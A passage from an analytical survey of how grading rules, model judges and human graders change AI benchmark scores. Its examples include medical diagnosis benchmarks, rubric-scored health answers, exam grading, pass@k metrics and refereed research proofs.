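| 4 | Right disease, but a secondary detail is missing or slightly wrong | Treatment stays largely the same |
| 3 | Right category, but a major error in cause, site or type | Changes the tests or the prognosis |
| 2 | Only superficially similar | Misdirects the tests |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap | Probably harmful |

Microsoft's rubric counts a score of 4 or 5 as correct, and its 4 is stricter than a 4 on Bond's scale. Lyme carditis and *Listeria* infection are both bacterial inflammations of the heart, but doctors usually treat serious Lyme carditis with ceftriaxone, which doesn't work against *Listeria*. Mistaking one for the other would probably count as a major error in cause and score a 3. A correct diagnosis listed with an unrelated one also scores a 3, so naming several possibilities loses the credit that a top-k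 score would give.

Even with this rubric, whether two diagnoses lead to the same treatment can depend on timing. Nori and colleagues say that doctors might treat "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*" identically. That is plausible on the first day, but once the laboratory has identified the bacterium, doctors choose the antibiotic based on it.

To check the judge, physicians at Microsoft independently graded 112 diagnoses, half from the company's best system and half from human doctors. They disagreed with the judge about whether a diagnosis was correct in only five cases, and in four of those they thought the judge was too strict. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.87 for the doctors' diagnoses but 0.70 for the system's. The check supports the judge's use of the cut-off, but it doesn't test whether patients whose diagnosis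 scored a 4 would get the right treatment, or how far the scores would fall if only a 5 counted.

Microsoft's best system scored 85.5%, o3 alone scored 78.6%, and 21 doctors averaged 19.9%. Each gave one final diagnosis, so list length did not affect the scores. But the doctors were all generalists, and they could not use search engines or other online sources because the answers are on the web. Their score therefore measures what they can do from memory, which isn't how they normally work. In the Google study, search raised clinicians' first-choice accuracy from 15.9% to 24.3%. A similar gain here would leave most of the gap in place.

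### The same diagnoses under two rules

Several studies scored the same output both strictly and leniently. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with and without a written diagnostic procedure and medical databases. Physicians used Bond's scale to grade the diagnoses for patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people whom ordinary care had failed to diagnose. For published cases, a program compared disease identifiers, and a model judge also accepted synonyms.

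*Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) compares GPT-4o with and without a list of candidate rare diseases from another model. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) required a matching disease code for an exact match. For an approximate match, they also accepted a broader category, similar wording, or any diagnosis on a list of reasonable alternatives. Each cell in the table gives the strict score, then the lenient one.

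| Study and lenient rule | Stronger system | Weaker system | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, physicians also accept very close diagnoses | 31.8%, 41.1% | 26.6%, 35.0% | 5.2, 6.1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, a model judge replaces identifier matching | 55.9%, 58.6% | 34.3%, 35.1% | 21.6, 23.5 |
| *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, "extremely relevant" counts | 55.8%, 64.6% | 22.8%, 42.7% | 33.0, 21.9 |
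| Chiu and colleagues, approximate matches count (Grok 3 Mini and Qwen 3) | 60%, 92% | 47%, 90% | 13, 2 |

The stronger system never fell behind, but its lead grew in some comparisons and shrank in others. Chiu and colleagues' approximate rule credited about 80% of each model's misses, which cut the lead to about a fifth of its size. With five guesses instead of one, both models reached 96% and the lead disappeared. The model judge used by Nguyen and colleagues credited a net 6% of the stronger system's misses and 1% of the weaker one's, which widened the lead. Some of the answers it credited were presumably correct diagnoses under another name, so leniency doesn't account for all of that difference. Ye's rebuilt answer key for database questions also widened the stronger system's lead.

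Changing the number of guesses allowed could change how the models ranked. When Chiu and colleagues had six models gather the findings themselves, Llama 4 Maverick tied for third place, with 23%, when only an exact first diagnosis counted. With five guesses it came last, with 27%, because its later guesses added only four points while Grok's added 13.

A headline score can also obscure the grading rule behind it. The abstract of *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) reports that their system, CaBot, identified the working diagnosis of 50 out of 72 patients (69%) referred to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. That figure counts every case in which CaBot named the right broad category. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 64% of cases and put the correct diagnosis first in 49%.

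The reference diagnoses are uncertain too, since 46 of the 72 patients had only a suggested diagnosis. In the 26 cases where the referral letter didn't mention the diagnosis, the three scores were 38%, 31% and 23%. Leaving out the cases with such a mention lowered the score more than any change of grading rule did.

### How well graders agree

Physicians often disagree about how close a list came to the correct diagnosis. The two physicians who graded GPT-4's lists for Kanjee and colleagues gave the same score in 66% of cases (kappa 0.57). The two graders in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* agreed in 84% of 143 cases (kappa 0.66). Both kappas are below 0.67, the minimum for a fair evaluation according to the retrieval textbook.

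Nguyen and colleagues report a much higher kappa, 0.909, but their two physicians gave different scores to 66 of 240 outputs (28%). The kappa is weighted, so one-step disagreements lower it only a little. That suits an average score, but a strict score depends entirely on the distinction between 4 and 5, and a high weighted kappa gives little assurance that the physicians agreed on it.

Whole lists may be harder to judge than single diagnoses. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second panel of physicians rescored 30 cases. The rank correlation with the first panel was 0.40 for the diagnosis and only 0.11 for the differential. On a set of 300 cases, a jury of language models reached correlations of 0.68 for the diagnosis and 0.52 for the differential. Thirty cases give only a rough estimate, but the two panels' scores for the lists were almost unrelated.

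McDuff and colleagues had one specialist grade each case, so their study can't show how much the choice of specialist mattered. They acknowledge that graders can disagree about whether a diagnosis is specific enough, and suspect that this is why their results for the shared cases differ from those of Kanjee and colleagues. Their own specialists may have disagreed about this too. The specialists gave 54% of AMIE's lists the grade for including the correct diagnosis, five points less than AMIE's top-10 score, perhaps because some of them recorded a list position for a near miss. For unaided clinicians, the two figures were nearly equal.

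Two model judges can disagree in the same way. *ASCENT* (2026) had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 label 313 pairs of diagnoses as correct, too specific, too broad, or other. GPT-4.1 labeled 225 correct and GPT-5.2 labeled 248, mostly because GPT-5.2 accepted diagnoses that GPT-4.1 labeled too specific. If diagnoses labeled too specific or too broad also earned credit, GPT-4.1 would be the more lenient judge, accepting 300 pairs to GPT-5.2's 285.

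Model judges are still better than simple word matching. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), a physician scored 400 lists without seeing the model judge's scores. The physician's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the judge's and 0.53 with the best measure based on shared words.

### The cost of near misses and long lists

The case for crediting near misses is that a doctor can often act on them. For this reason, *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) counts a broader disease category as correct in its secondary analyses. The category may be enough, for example, to send a patient to the right specialist.

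A diagnosis can be close to the correct one and still leave the patient without the right treatment. In one of Chiu and colleagues' cases, a model correctly recognised acute pancreatitis but not the duodenal ulcer that had caused it, and it never ordered the test that could have pointed to the ulcer. In another case, a model suspected a stroke in the brainstem but ordered a type of scan that often misses such strokes. When the scan showed nothing new, the model instead diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, in which the blockage clears by itself. The two conditions are closely related, but confusing them could delay treatment for a stroke.

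Long lists also give doctors more wrong diagnoses to rule out. GPT-4's lists averaged nine entries, and the correct diagnosis, when listed, was in position 2.5 on average. A doctor who investigated each suggestion in order and stopped at the correct one would find 45 correct diagnoses over the 70 cases and rule out about 290 wrong ones. A doctor who investigated only the first suggestion would find 27 and rule out 43. Using the full lists would therefore add 18 correct diagnoses, with about 14 more false leads for each. The actual amount of work is lower, because one test can rule out several conditions and some need no test. Even 14 false leads may be worth investigating to find a disease that is dangerous but treatable.

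In Microsoft's benchmark, o3's tests and visits cost $7,850 per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors'. Nori and colleagues suggest that stronger models order more tests because they consider more diagnoses. Their own system matched o3's accuracy for about $2,400 in one configuration, so a broad list doesn't have to be expensive if the system chooses its tests well. But every patient in the benchmark was seriously ill or hard to diagnose. Without healthy patients, it can't be used to measure how often a system would order unnecessary tests.

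A score can also penalize extra entries directly. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* had judges rate whole lists, on the grounds that a useful list must also leave out irrelevant diseases. *EarlyDx* (2026) uses F1, which combines recall with the share of entries that are correct. If a patient has one disease, a list of ten that includes it scores 0.18 and a list of three that includes it scores 0.50, whereas a top-10 score gives both full credit. F1 probably penalizes cautious lists too much, since a doctor may be right to list a heart attack even if the patient turns out to have indigestion.

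Clinicians in the Google study took about as long to revise their lists with AMIE (7.3 minutes) as with search (7.2 minutes), so reading the model's lists doesn't seem to be the main burden. But their final lists included the correct diagnosis in only 51.8% of cases, while AMIE's own lists did so in 59.1%, so a top-10 score overstated what these clinicians got from the model. Interviews suggested that they stuck to their first ideas and sometimes misled AMIE with their questions.

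Randomised trials measure that benefit more directly. Chen and colleagues gave physicians rare-disease cases to diagnose, with either internet search alone or search plus their model, RaDaR. Accuracy was 21 points higher with RaDaR. Their other main result depends more on the scoring rule. For 61% of 113 patients whose past records they examined, RaDaR listed the eventual diagnosis before doctors first suspected it. The potential gain averaged 1.87 months. But each list could contain ten diseases, and patients had made an average of 4.5 hospital visits before doctors suspected the diagnosis, so a doctor could have seen up to 45 entries for an average patient without knowing which was right.

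## Long answers scored by rubric

A case report ends in one diagnosis, but a reply to a patient's question can be partly right. Evaluators usually score such replies with a rubric, a list of criteria worth different numbers of points, and a model judge decides which criteria the reply meets. This resembles TREC's nugget scoring, except that a rubric can also subtract points for mistakes. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available.

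Suppose someone who never eats fruit has bleeding gums and asks what is wrong and what to do. The last two columns show the same reply's scores, first with the criteria as written and then with each double criterion split in two.

| Criterion | Points | What the reply does | As written | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names vitamin C deficiency as the cause | 4 | Names it | 4 | 4 |
| Recommends at least one of: fruit, vitamin C tablets | 4 | Recommends fruit | 4 | 2 |
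| Mentions all of: a blood test, slow-healing wounds | 4 | Mentions the test | 0 | 2 |
| Makes at least one mistake: calls scurvy contagious, calls it untreatable | −4 | Calls it contagious | −4 | −2 |
| Score | | | 4/12 = 33% | 6/12 = 50% |

When a rubric criterion awards points for listed content, "at least one of" is the lenient wording because an answer with half the content gets full credit, and "all of" is strict because the same answer gets nothing. For a penalty, "at least one of" becomes the strict wording, since one mistake loses as many points as two.

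Splitting a criterion isn't always fairer. Fruit and tablets both supply vitamin C, so a reply that recommends only fruit has given good advice and shouldn't lose two points. *Rubricon* (2026) advises rubric writers to split a criterion that asks for the Greek alphabet and its number of letters, but to keep a place's longitude and latitude together, since one is little use without the other. The judge's instructions also affect strictness. In *CoCA* (2026), the judge must reject a criterion if any part of it is missing, but a list after "such as" or "including" is optional.

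Some rubrics let the judge mark a criterion as partly met. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of research reports, measures agreement between people and model judges by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. Agreement was 0.53 to 0.57 with three verdicts and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. *DRBench Pro* (2026) also reports higher agreement with two verdicts for all three of its judges, and therefore counts partly met criteria as not met. Part of the increase comes from having fewer options, because random guessing among equally common verdicts would score about 0.33 with three and 0.50 with two.

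### Splitting the double criteria

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) measures how much bundled criteria affect medical benchmarks. Dixit and Hosseini split each bundled criterion into equally weighted parts and had the same model grade the same replies again. HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. MentalHealthBench has 1,215 conversations, and 39% of its criteria are penalties. The table covers the conversations that every compared model had answered.

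| | HealthBench Professional | MentalHealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 6 | 4 |
| Conversations | 512 | 1,215 |
| Share of "at least one of" criteria that are penalties | 11% | 53% |
| Change in score, Qwen3.8 27B as judge | −2.9 to −1.7 points | +0.5 to +1.4 points |
| Change in score, GLM-5.3 Flash as judge | −2.2 to −0.6 points | −0.1 to +1.8 points |
| Kendall's tau, before and after | 1.00 | 1.00 |

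The different shares of penalties help explain why scores moved in opposite directions. On HealthBench Professional, splitting only the "at least one of" criteria lowered every model's score, while splitting only the "all of" criteria raised it. A judge that had simply become stricter between the two rounds would have lowered scores in both cases. The rise on MentalHealthBench is less certain, because only three of the eight changes were clearly distinguishable from zero.

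The effect is larger on some conversations than the averages suggest. In one run with GPT-5.4 as judge, splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 15.9 points on the conversations that had such a criterion. On a third benchmark, LiveMedBench, the effect was less than one point, partly because replies there less often satisfied exactly one of the alternatives.

The unchanged rankings are weak evidence of stability. Six models make 15 pairs, so one swap would lower tau to 0.87, below Voorhees's threshold of 0.9. With four models, one swap would lower it to 0.67. Even if the 15 pairs were independent, seeing no swaps would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true swap rate of up to 18%, which would mean a tau of about 0.64 among a larger number of models.

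Most of the pairs were also unlikely to swap ranks. With Qwen as the judge, the six models' score changes differed by at most 1.2 points, and only two neighbouring pairs started closer together than that. When Dixit and Hosseini added a seventh model, which shared only 313 conversations with the others, two of the original six swapped under the GLM judge. Those two were 0.3 points apart on the 313 conversations, compared with 2.1 on the full 512.

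Changing the judge affected the models' order more than splitting the criteria did. GLM-5.2 led Qwen3.8 27B by 1.9 points when Qwen was the judge, but trailed it by 0.6 points when GLM-5.3 Flash was. The study therefore supports comparisons between models several points apart, but provides little evidence about models a point or two apart.

### Physicians and model judges on HealthBench

OpenAI's original HealthBench, released in 2025, has a large set of physicians' verdicts for checking the judge. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. In each of 29,511 cases, physicians judged whether one reply met one criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They considered the criterion met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement in about 65% of cases, and kappa is only about 0.37.

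The model judge, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the conversation's theme. The judge therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves, but 94% of the cases had only two physicians, so there was usually no majority when they disagreed.

Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous. When the medical question itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13%, the same rate as in cases with no uncertainty of either kind.

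A judge can match physicians on this test and still give very different scores from other judges. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares three judges' scores for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, at low reasoning effort. Gemma and Qwen graded the same replies, while the GPT-4.1 scores come from OpenAI's own run.

| Judge | All of HealthBench | Hard conversations | General criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
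| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 22.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9% | 34.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

Qwen scores the hard conversations more than twice as high as GPT-4.1 does. Gemma is more lenient than GPT-4.1 overall but stricter on the 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, so subtracting a constant wouldn't make their scores comparable.

The physicians' verdicts cover only those general criteria, on which Gemma had a macro F1 of 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians themselves. That test doesn't measure how lenient Gemma is on criteria written for a single conversation, where it gave more credit than GPT-4.1.

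### Agreement above the human level

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with experts in military planning. Models read 10 to 12 documents about an invented crisis and write a brief on the problem that a military staff must solve. The benchmark has 1,257 criteria, each graded pass or fail with no partial credit. Some add 9, 5 or 2 points when met, and others subtract 5 or 9 points if the brief makes a specified mistake.

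Four trained planners graded the same 190 items. The judge, GPT-5.6, matched their majority with a kappa of 0.54, while the planners' average kappa with each other was 0.43. But a majority is easier to agree with than an individual, because the planners' errors partly cancel out. The comparison also excludes the 26 items on which the planners split two against two, which were presumably among the hardest.

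Suppose each of four planners gives the right verdict 80% of the time, independently, and half of the items should pass. Any two planners would agree on 68% of the items, for a kappa of 0.36. Excluding ties, the majority verdict would be right 97% of the time. A fifth, equally accurate planner would match that majority on 78% of the remaining items, for a kappa of 0.56. The real judge also matched the majority on 78%.

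In fairer comparisons from the same study, the judge did slightly worse than the planners. Its average kappa with individual planners was 0.40, while the planners averaged 0.43 with each other. The planners averaged 0.52 when each was compared with the majority of the other three, and the judge scored 0.46 against the same majorities. These figures may still overstate the judge's agreement, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had chosen its instructions using the same sample.

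The same effect appears in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), where models' agreement with human coders rose by 0.08 on average when they were compared with the coders' majority instead of with individual coders.

Agreement can also be uneven across the rubric, which an overall kappa of 0.54 doesn't show. On the items for the most serious mistakes, which deduct 9 points each, the judge reported the mistake on 45% and a majority of the experts did so on 9%. However, there were only 22 such items, and the graders found the negative wording confusing.

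A judge may also agree with most experts because it shares their leniency. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 answers to a mock Thai bar exam. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that resembles kappa but works for any number of graders, was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models.

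The difference came entirely from one question; on the other two, alpha was 0.75 for both groups. The grading rules for that question didn't specify how to treat an answer that reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive statute. Two examiners gave such near misses 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 graded in or near the lenient range, and none consistently matched the strict examiner. Picking the judge that best matches the majority of these examiners therefore means picking a lenient one, although the strict reading was also defensible.

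Judges that are made to agree more with each other don't necessarily agree more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of rubrics on which five judges disagreed most. For news summaries, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose by 0.07, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. On a HealthBench sample, neither kind of agreement improved.

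The comparison with planners in MA-Bench supports using the judge to apply the rubric roughly as another planner would. It doesn't show that a higher-scoring brief is better. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that showing this would require experts to read the documents and rate whole briefs.

### Telling the grader to be strict

The instructions given to the judge can change scores even if the rubric stays the same. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had language models grade two university computer-science exams. Two people had independently graded every student. 570 students took the first exam, in computer vision, which was worth 35 points. The two people's totals differed by 2.61 points on average. The researchers measured a model's error as the average distance between its totals and the mean of the two human totals.

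The neutral instructions described the model as a "strict but fair" teaching assistant. The strict version described it as harsh, told it to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and forbade partial credit for any task that didn't run correctly. With this version, 14 of 17 open-weight models made errors of at least 8 points, and three of them gave almost every student zero.

The sentence banning partial credit caused much of the problem. Adding it alone made two of the three models tested stop grading. Replacing "harsh" with "fair" while keeping the other sentences hardly helped. Some submissions received a zero even though the model's explanation listed points earned. These made up 20% and 43% of the zeros in two runs that the researchers checked by hand.

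One possible reason is that the ban contradicted the rubric, which split each task into separately scored parts. But removing that split made the errors worse, so the contradiction can't be the whole explanation.

The second exam, in machine learning, had 1,038 students and was worth about 65 points. The two human totals differed by 5.13 points on average. On this exam, the strict instructions made ten of the open-weight models worse but improved seven. Most models had been too generous under the neutral instructions, so the added strictness offset part of their error.

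Commercial models didn't collapse under the strict instructions, but their errors also changed. The table gives average errors in points.

| Model and exam | Neutral | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, computer vision | 1.86 | 2.75 | 1.79 |
| GPT-5.5, computer vision | 2.43 | 4.43 | 2.25 |
| GPT-5.4, computer vision | 4.69 | 6.90 | 2.69 |
| GPT-5.4, machine learning | 4.30 | 5.11 | 8.30 |
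| Gemini Flash-Lite, machine learning | 7.53 | 9.02 | 17.86 |

Lenient instructions nearly halved GPT-5.4's error on the first exam, where the model had been too harsh, and nearly doubled its error on the second. An evaluator therefore can't choose the right tone for the instructions without human grades from the same exam. The evaluator can also use those grades to train a model. After Habibullah and colleagues trained five small models on about 3,900 human-graded answers from both exams, the harsh instructions changed the models' errors by at most 0.32 points.

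### With and without the official answer

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) found that the choice of judge barely affected scores. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges 0.2%. All six judges' average marks were within 1.2 percentage points of the panel's mean.

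Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. The table uses the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from the judges.

| What the judge received | Intraclass correlation | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 | |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +1.6 points |
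| Neither | 0.628 | +7.4 points |

Lin's experiment never tested the criteria without the official answer, so it doesn't quite establish his conclusion that the official answer accounts for nearly all of the effect. Three of the 12 questions also had no official answer to remove. HealthBench's judges work roughly like the untested case, with criteria but no official answer, and their scores for one model differed by up to 16 points.

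The exam study is compatible with Lin's result, even though its graders failed despite having the official solution. Lin gave fairly capable judges from two model families the same instructions. Habibullah and colleagues varied the instructions and included much weaker models, whose errors on the first exam ranged from 2.85 to 7.49 points even with neutral wording. An official answer may make capable judges nearly interchangeable, but a bad instruction can still mislead a weak one.

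Lin also had no human grades for comparison. The six judges gave the official answers 99% on average and blank sheets zero. This check tested only the two ends of the scale, so it would not reveal whether all six were too generous with near misses, which fall in between.

Other studies support giving judges the official answer when a question has a definite solution. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tests judges on questions about solar-cell materials. Without the answer key, the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of the wrong answers, and its grades put accuracy at 62%, more than twice the true figure.

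Judges also tend to trust whatever solution they receive. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, found that models made smaller grading errors on structured physics questions when given official solutions, and larger ones when given deliberately false solutions. Even with the false solutions, the models ranked the answers in largely the same order, so a mistake in the answer key could distort the absolute scores more than the ranking.

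Guidance helped much less with essays. Yeadon and colleagues had models grade 55 scripts of five physics essays each, and marking guidance didn't bring the models' ranking closer to the human markers' ranking. Showing the models example essays with marks brought their average close to the human average, but the agreement in ranking stayed near zero. In Lin's experiment, the judges' scores for the six sets of essays were within four percentage points of each other, whatever guidance the judges had. Lin's essays may have been that similar, and human markers may be too inconsistent to provide a reliable order. But an evaluator who checked only the average mark would have missed the disagreement between the models and the human markers over which physics essays were better.

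## Mathematics and physics problems with several attempts

Many problems in mathematics and physics have a single final answer that a program can compare with the reference. This makes it easy to let a model try the same problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is accepted. It resembles the top-k scores for lists of diagnoses, except that the k candidates come from separate attempts and have no order.

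Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so evaluators usually run a larger number, n, and count the c correct ones. They then work out how often k attempts drawn at random from the n would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 3 of 10 attempts are correct, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain no correct attempt. The chance of drawing only failures is therefore 21/45, and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45 = 0.53. The simpler calculation, 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, gives estimates that are too low on average.

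A stricter rule requires all k attempts to succeed. Both attempts succeed in only 3 of the 45 pairs, so the same ten attempts score 0.07 under that rule. A system that submits one attempt at random scores 0.30. If it makes two attempts and submits one, it can reach 0.53, but only if it always recognises a correct attempt.

These rules reward different kinds of system. Suppose one system always solves the same half of the problems, and another has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. Both average 50%. With four attempts, the first still scores 50% under either rule, while the second scores 94% if any attempt counts and 6% if all four must succeed.

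*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder real case. On 116 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 64.9% over four attempts and GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 51.1%. But GLM solved 78.4% of the questions at least once, compared with 74.1% for Gemini, a lead of only five questions. GLM could also use tools, while Gemini couldn't. Still, someone who can recognise a correct answer among several attempts might prefer GLM, though Gemini is the better choice for anyone who has to trust the first answer.

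### Who picks the right attempt

Pass@k describes what a user gets if the user can tell which attempt succeeded. A proof checker such as Lean makes this possible by verifying every step of a proof written in a formal language. If one of 100 attempts passes, the other 99 have wasted only computing time.

The checker can't verify that the formal statement is the right one. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on ten mathematical results from OpenAI, notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem. If the statement is accidentally easier than the problem, extra attempts make it more likely that one of them proves the statement without solving the problem.

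Without such a checker, a system has to choose which attempt to submit. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for olympiad problems that writes 128 proofs in the first round and checks each one 64 times. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 checks return a usable score and all of those approve. The search can run for up to eight rounds, but the system submits only one proof for grading, so its score depends on how well it chooses among proofs as well as how well it writes them.

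OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* covers the company's attempts at a set of unpublished research problems in mathematics. For some problems, it presents the best of a few attempts. People selected these, so the results reflect their judgment as well as the model's ability.

### Does the judge read the reasoning?

Pass@k also credits correct answers that a model reached by a lucky guess or bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@k to exclude these. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An attempt counts only if its final answer is correct and a model judge approves the reasoning. The formula is the same, except that c is the number of attempts that meet both conditions.

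Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether judges notice bad reasoning. They took 720 correct solutions by two Qwen3.5 models to competition and exam problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and used a program to make four damaged copies of each. Three judges assessed every version three times, with the majority deciding. Wen and colleagues had used one of these judges, R1-distill.

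| Version of the solution | V4-Flash accepts | Qwen3.6 accepts | R1-distill accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer used throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

All three judges accepted solutions with a changed number as readily as intact ones, so their verdicts didn't show whether a solution had that kind of error. Requiring all three of a judge's verdicts to be favourable didn't help. It lowered Qwen3.6's acceptance rate from 98% to 81% for both intact and changed solutions.

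The last two rows can't affect CoT-Pass@k directly, because an attempt with a wrong final answer already fails, but they help explain the judges' behaviour. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted more wrong answers when the reasoning contained the same wrong value, even though more of the mathematics was then wrong. They seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. R1-distill accepted most wrong answers in both cases.

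A judge might reasonably treat one changed number as a minor slip. The researchers didn't check by hand whether each change affected later steps. The judges also rejected many unedited solutions from older models, as the next table shows for the four benchmarks with 64 attempts per question. The older models are from the Qwen2.5 family, and the newer ones are from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

| | Older models | Newer models |
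|---|---|---|
| Correct answers whose reasoning Qwen3.6 approved | 61.6% | 94.8% |
| Correct answers whose reasoning Gemma 4 approved | 62.7% | 93.2% |
| Pass@1 minus CoT-Pass@1, Qwen3.6 as judge | 2.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Pass@64 minus CoT-Pass@64, Qwen3.6 as judge | 19.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Pass@64 minus CoT-Pass@64, Gemma 4 as judge | 19.9 points | 4.4 points |

The judges must have reacted to something in the older models' reasoning, although the audit doesn't establish whether those rejections were right.

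The gap between the two scores can disappear at k = 64 even if the judge is strict. With 64 attempts, a question loses credit only if the judge rejects every correct solution. Suppose the judge rejects nine out of ten correct solutions at random. A question with two correct solutions then loses credit 81% of the time, but one with 40 loses it about 1.5% of the time. Questions that the older models solved typically had at most eight correct solutions, and the judge rejected all of them in 80 of 116 such cases. Questions that the newer models solved typically had at least 33, and the judge rejected all of them in one of 287 cases.

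The number of correct solutions doesn't explain the whole difference between the generations. When a question had only one or two correct solutions, Qwen3.6 still approved 66% of the newer models' solutions and 23% of the older models'.

The remaining gap can depend on the judge. When the Qwen3.5 models reasoned at length before answering, the gap at k = 64 was 5.7 points when Gemma 4 judged the solutions and 1.4 points when Qwen3.6 judged the same ones. Gemma 4 often reached its length limit before giving a verdict, and Taşaltı and colleagues calculate that this could account for up to 93% of the 5.7-point gap. The solvers' length limit had a far larger effect on the score. On one set of 30 English competition problems, raising this limit increased Pass@64 from 40.0% to 96.7%, while the gap stayed at zero.

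### Partial credit for proofs

When the task is to write a proof, there may be no final answer to compare, so experts have to read it. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, report how four AI systems did on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Two or three specialists refereed each of the 39 proofs without knowing which system had written it. The editors then gave each proof one of four grades:

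- Essentially flawless: any disagreements are about style.
- Minor revisions: there are a few errors that are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but fixing the proof takes significant effort.
- Reject: the strategy can't clearly be saved.

Referees who were unsure whether an error was minor had to judge whether a mathematician in the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction.

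That is close to the definition of "almost correct" in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which grades olympiad proofs at 7, 6, 1 or 0 points. A proof earns six points if its core argument is sound but it has small gaps or minor calculation errors. A proof that leaves out a major component doesn't qualify, and substantial partial progress earns only one point. The last column below applies those points to the First Proof grades, in the same order.

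| System | Flawless | Flawless or minor revisions | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 56% |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 46% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 47% |
| Momus | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9% |

ProofCouncil produced no output for one problem because of a technical fault, which counts as a failure here. Switching between the strict and lenient rules doesn't reverse the order of any two systems, but ChatGPT ties with ProofCouncil under the strict rule and with UCLA's system under the lenient rule.

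Pooling the systems, so that a problem counts if any of them solved it, is more lenient still. At least one system gave a flawless proof on three problems, and a proof that was flawless or needed minor revisions on seven. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best model got "six or seven of the 10 questions basically right". The editors' grades support six for the best system, and only two of those proofs were flawless. The seventh may be the problem it lost to the technical fault, which the editors thought it would plausibly have solved.

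The strict count is also misleading. Abouzaid and colleagues told referees to give a correct, comprehensible proof at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. Most of the 12 proofs graded "minor revisions" seem to have fallen short of "flawless" because of their writing or citations. One copied parts of its argument almost line by line from a published paper it didn't cite, and a journal would probably reject it immediately. Readers can still use such a proof to find out whether the theorem is true, even if they can't publish it.

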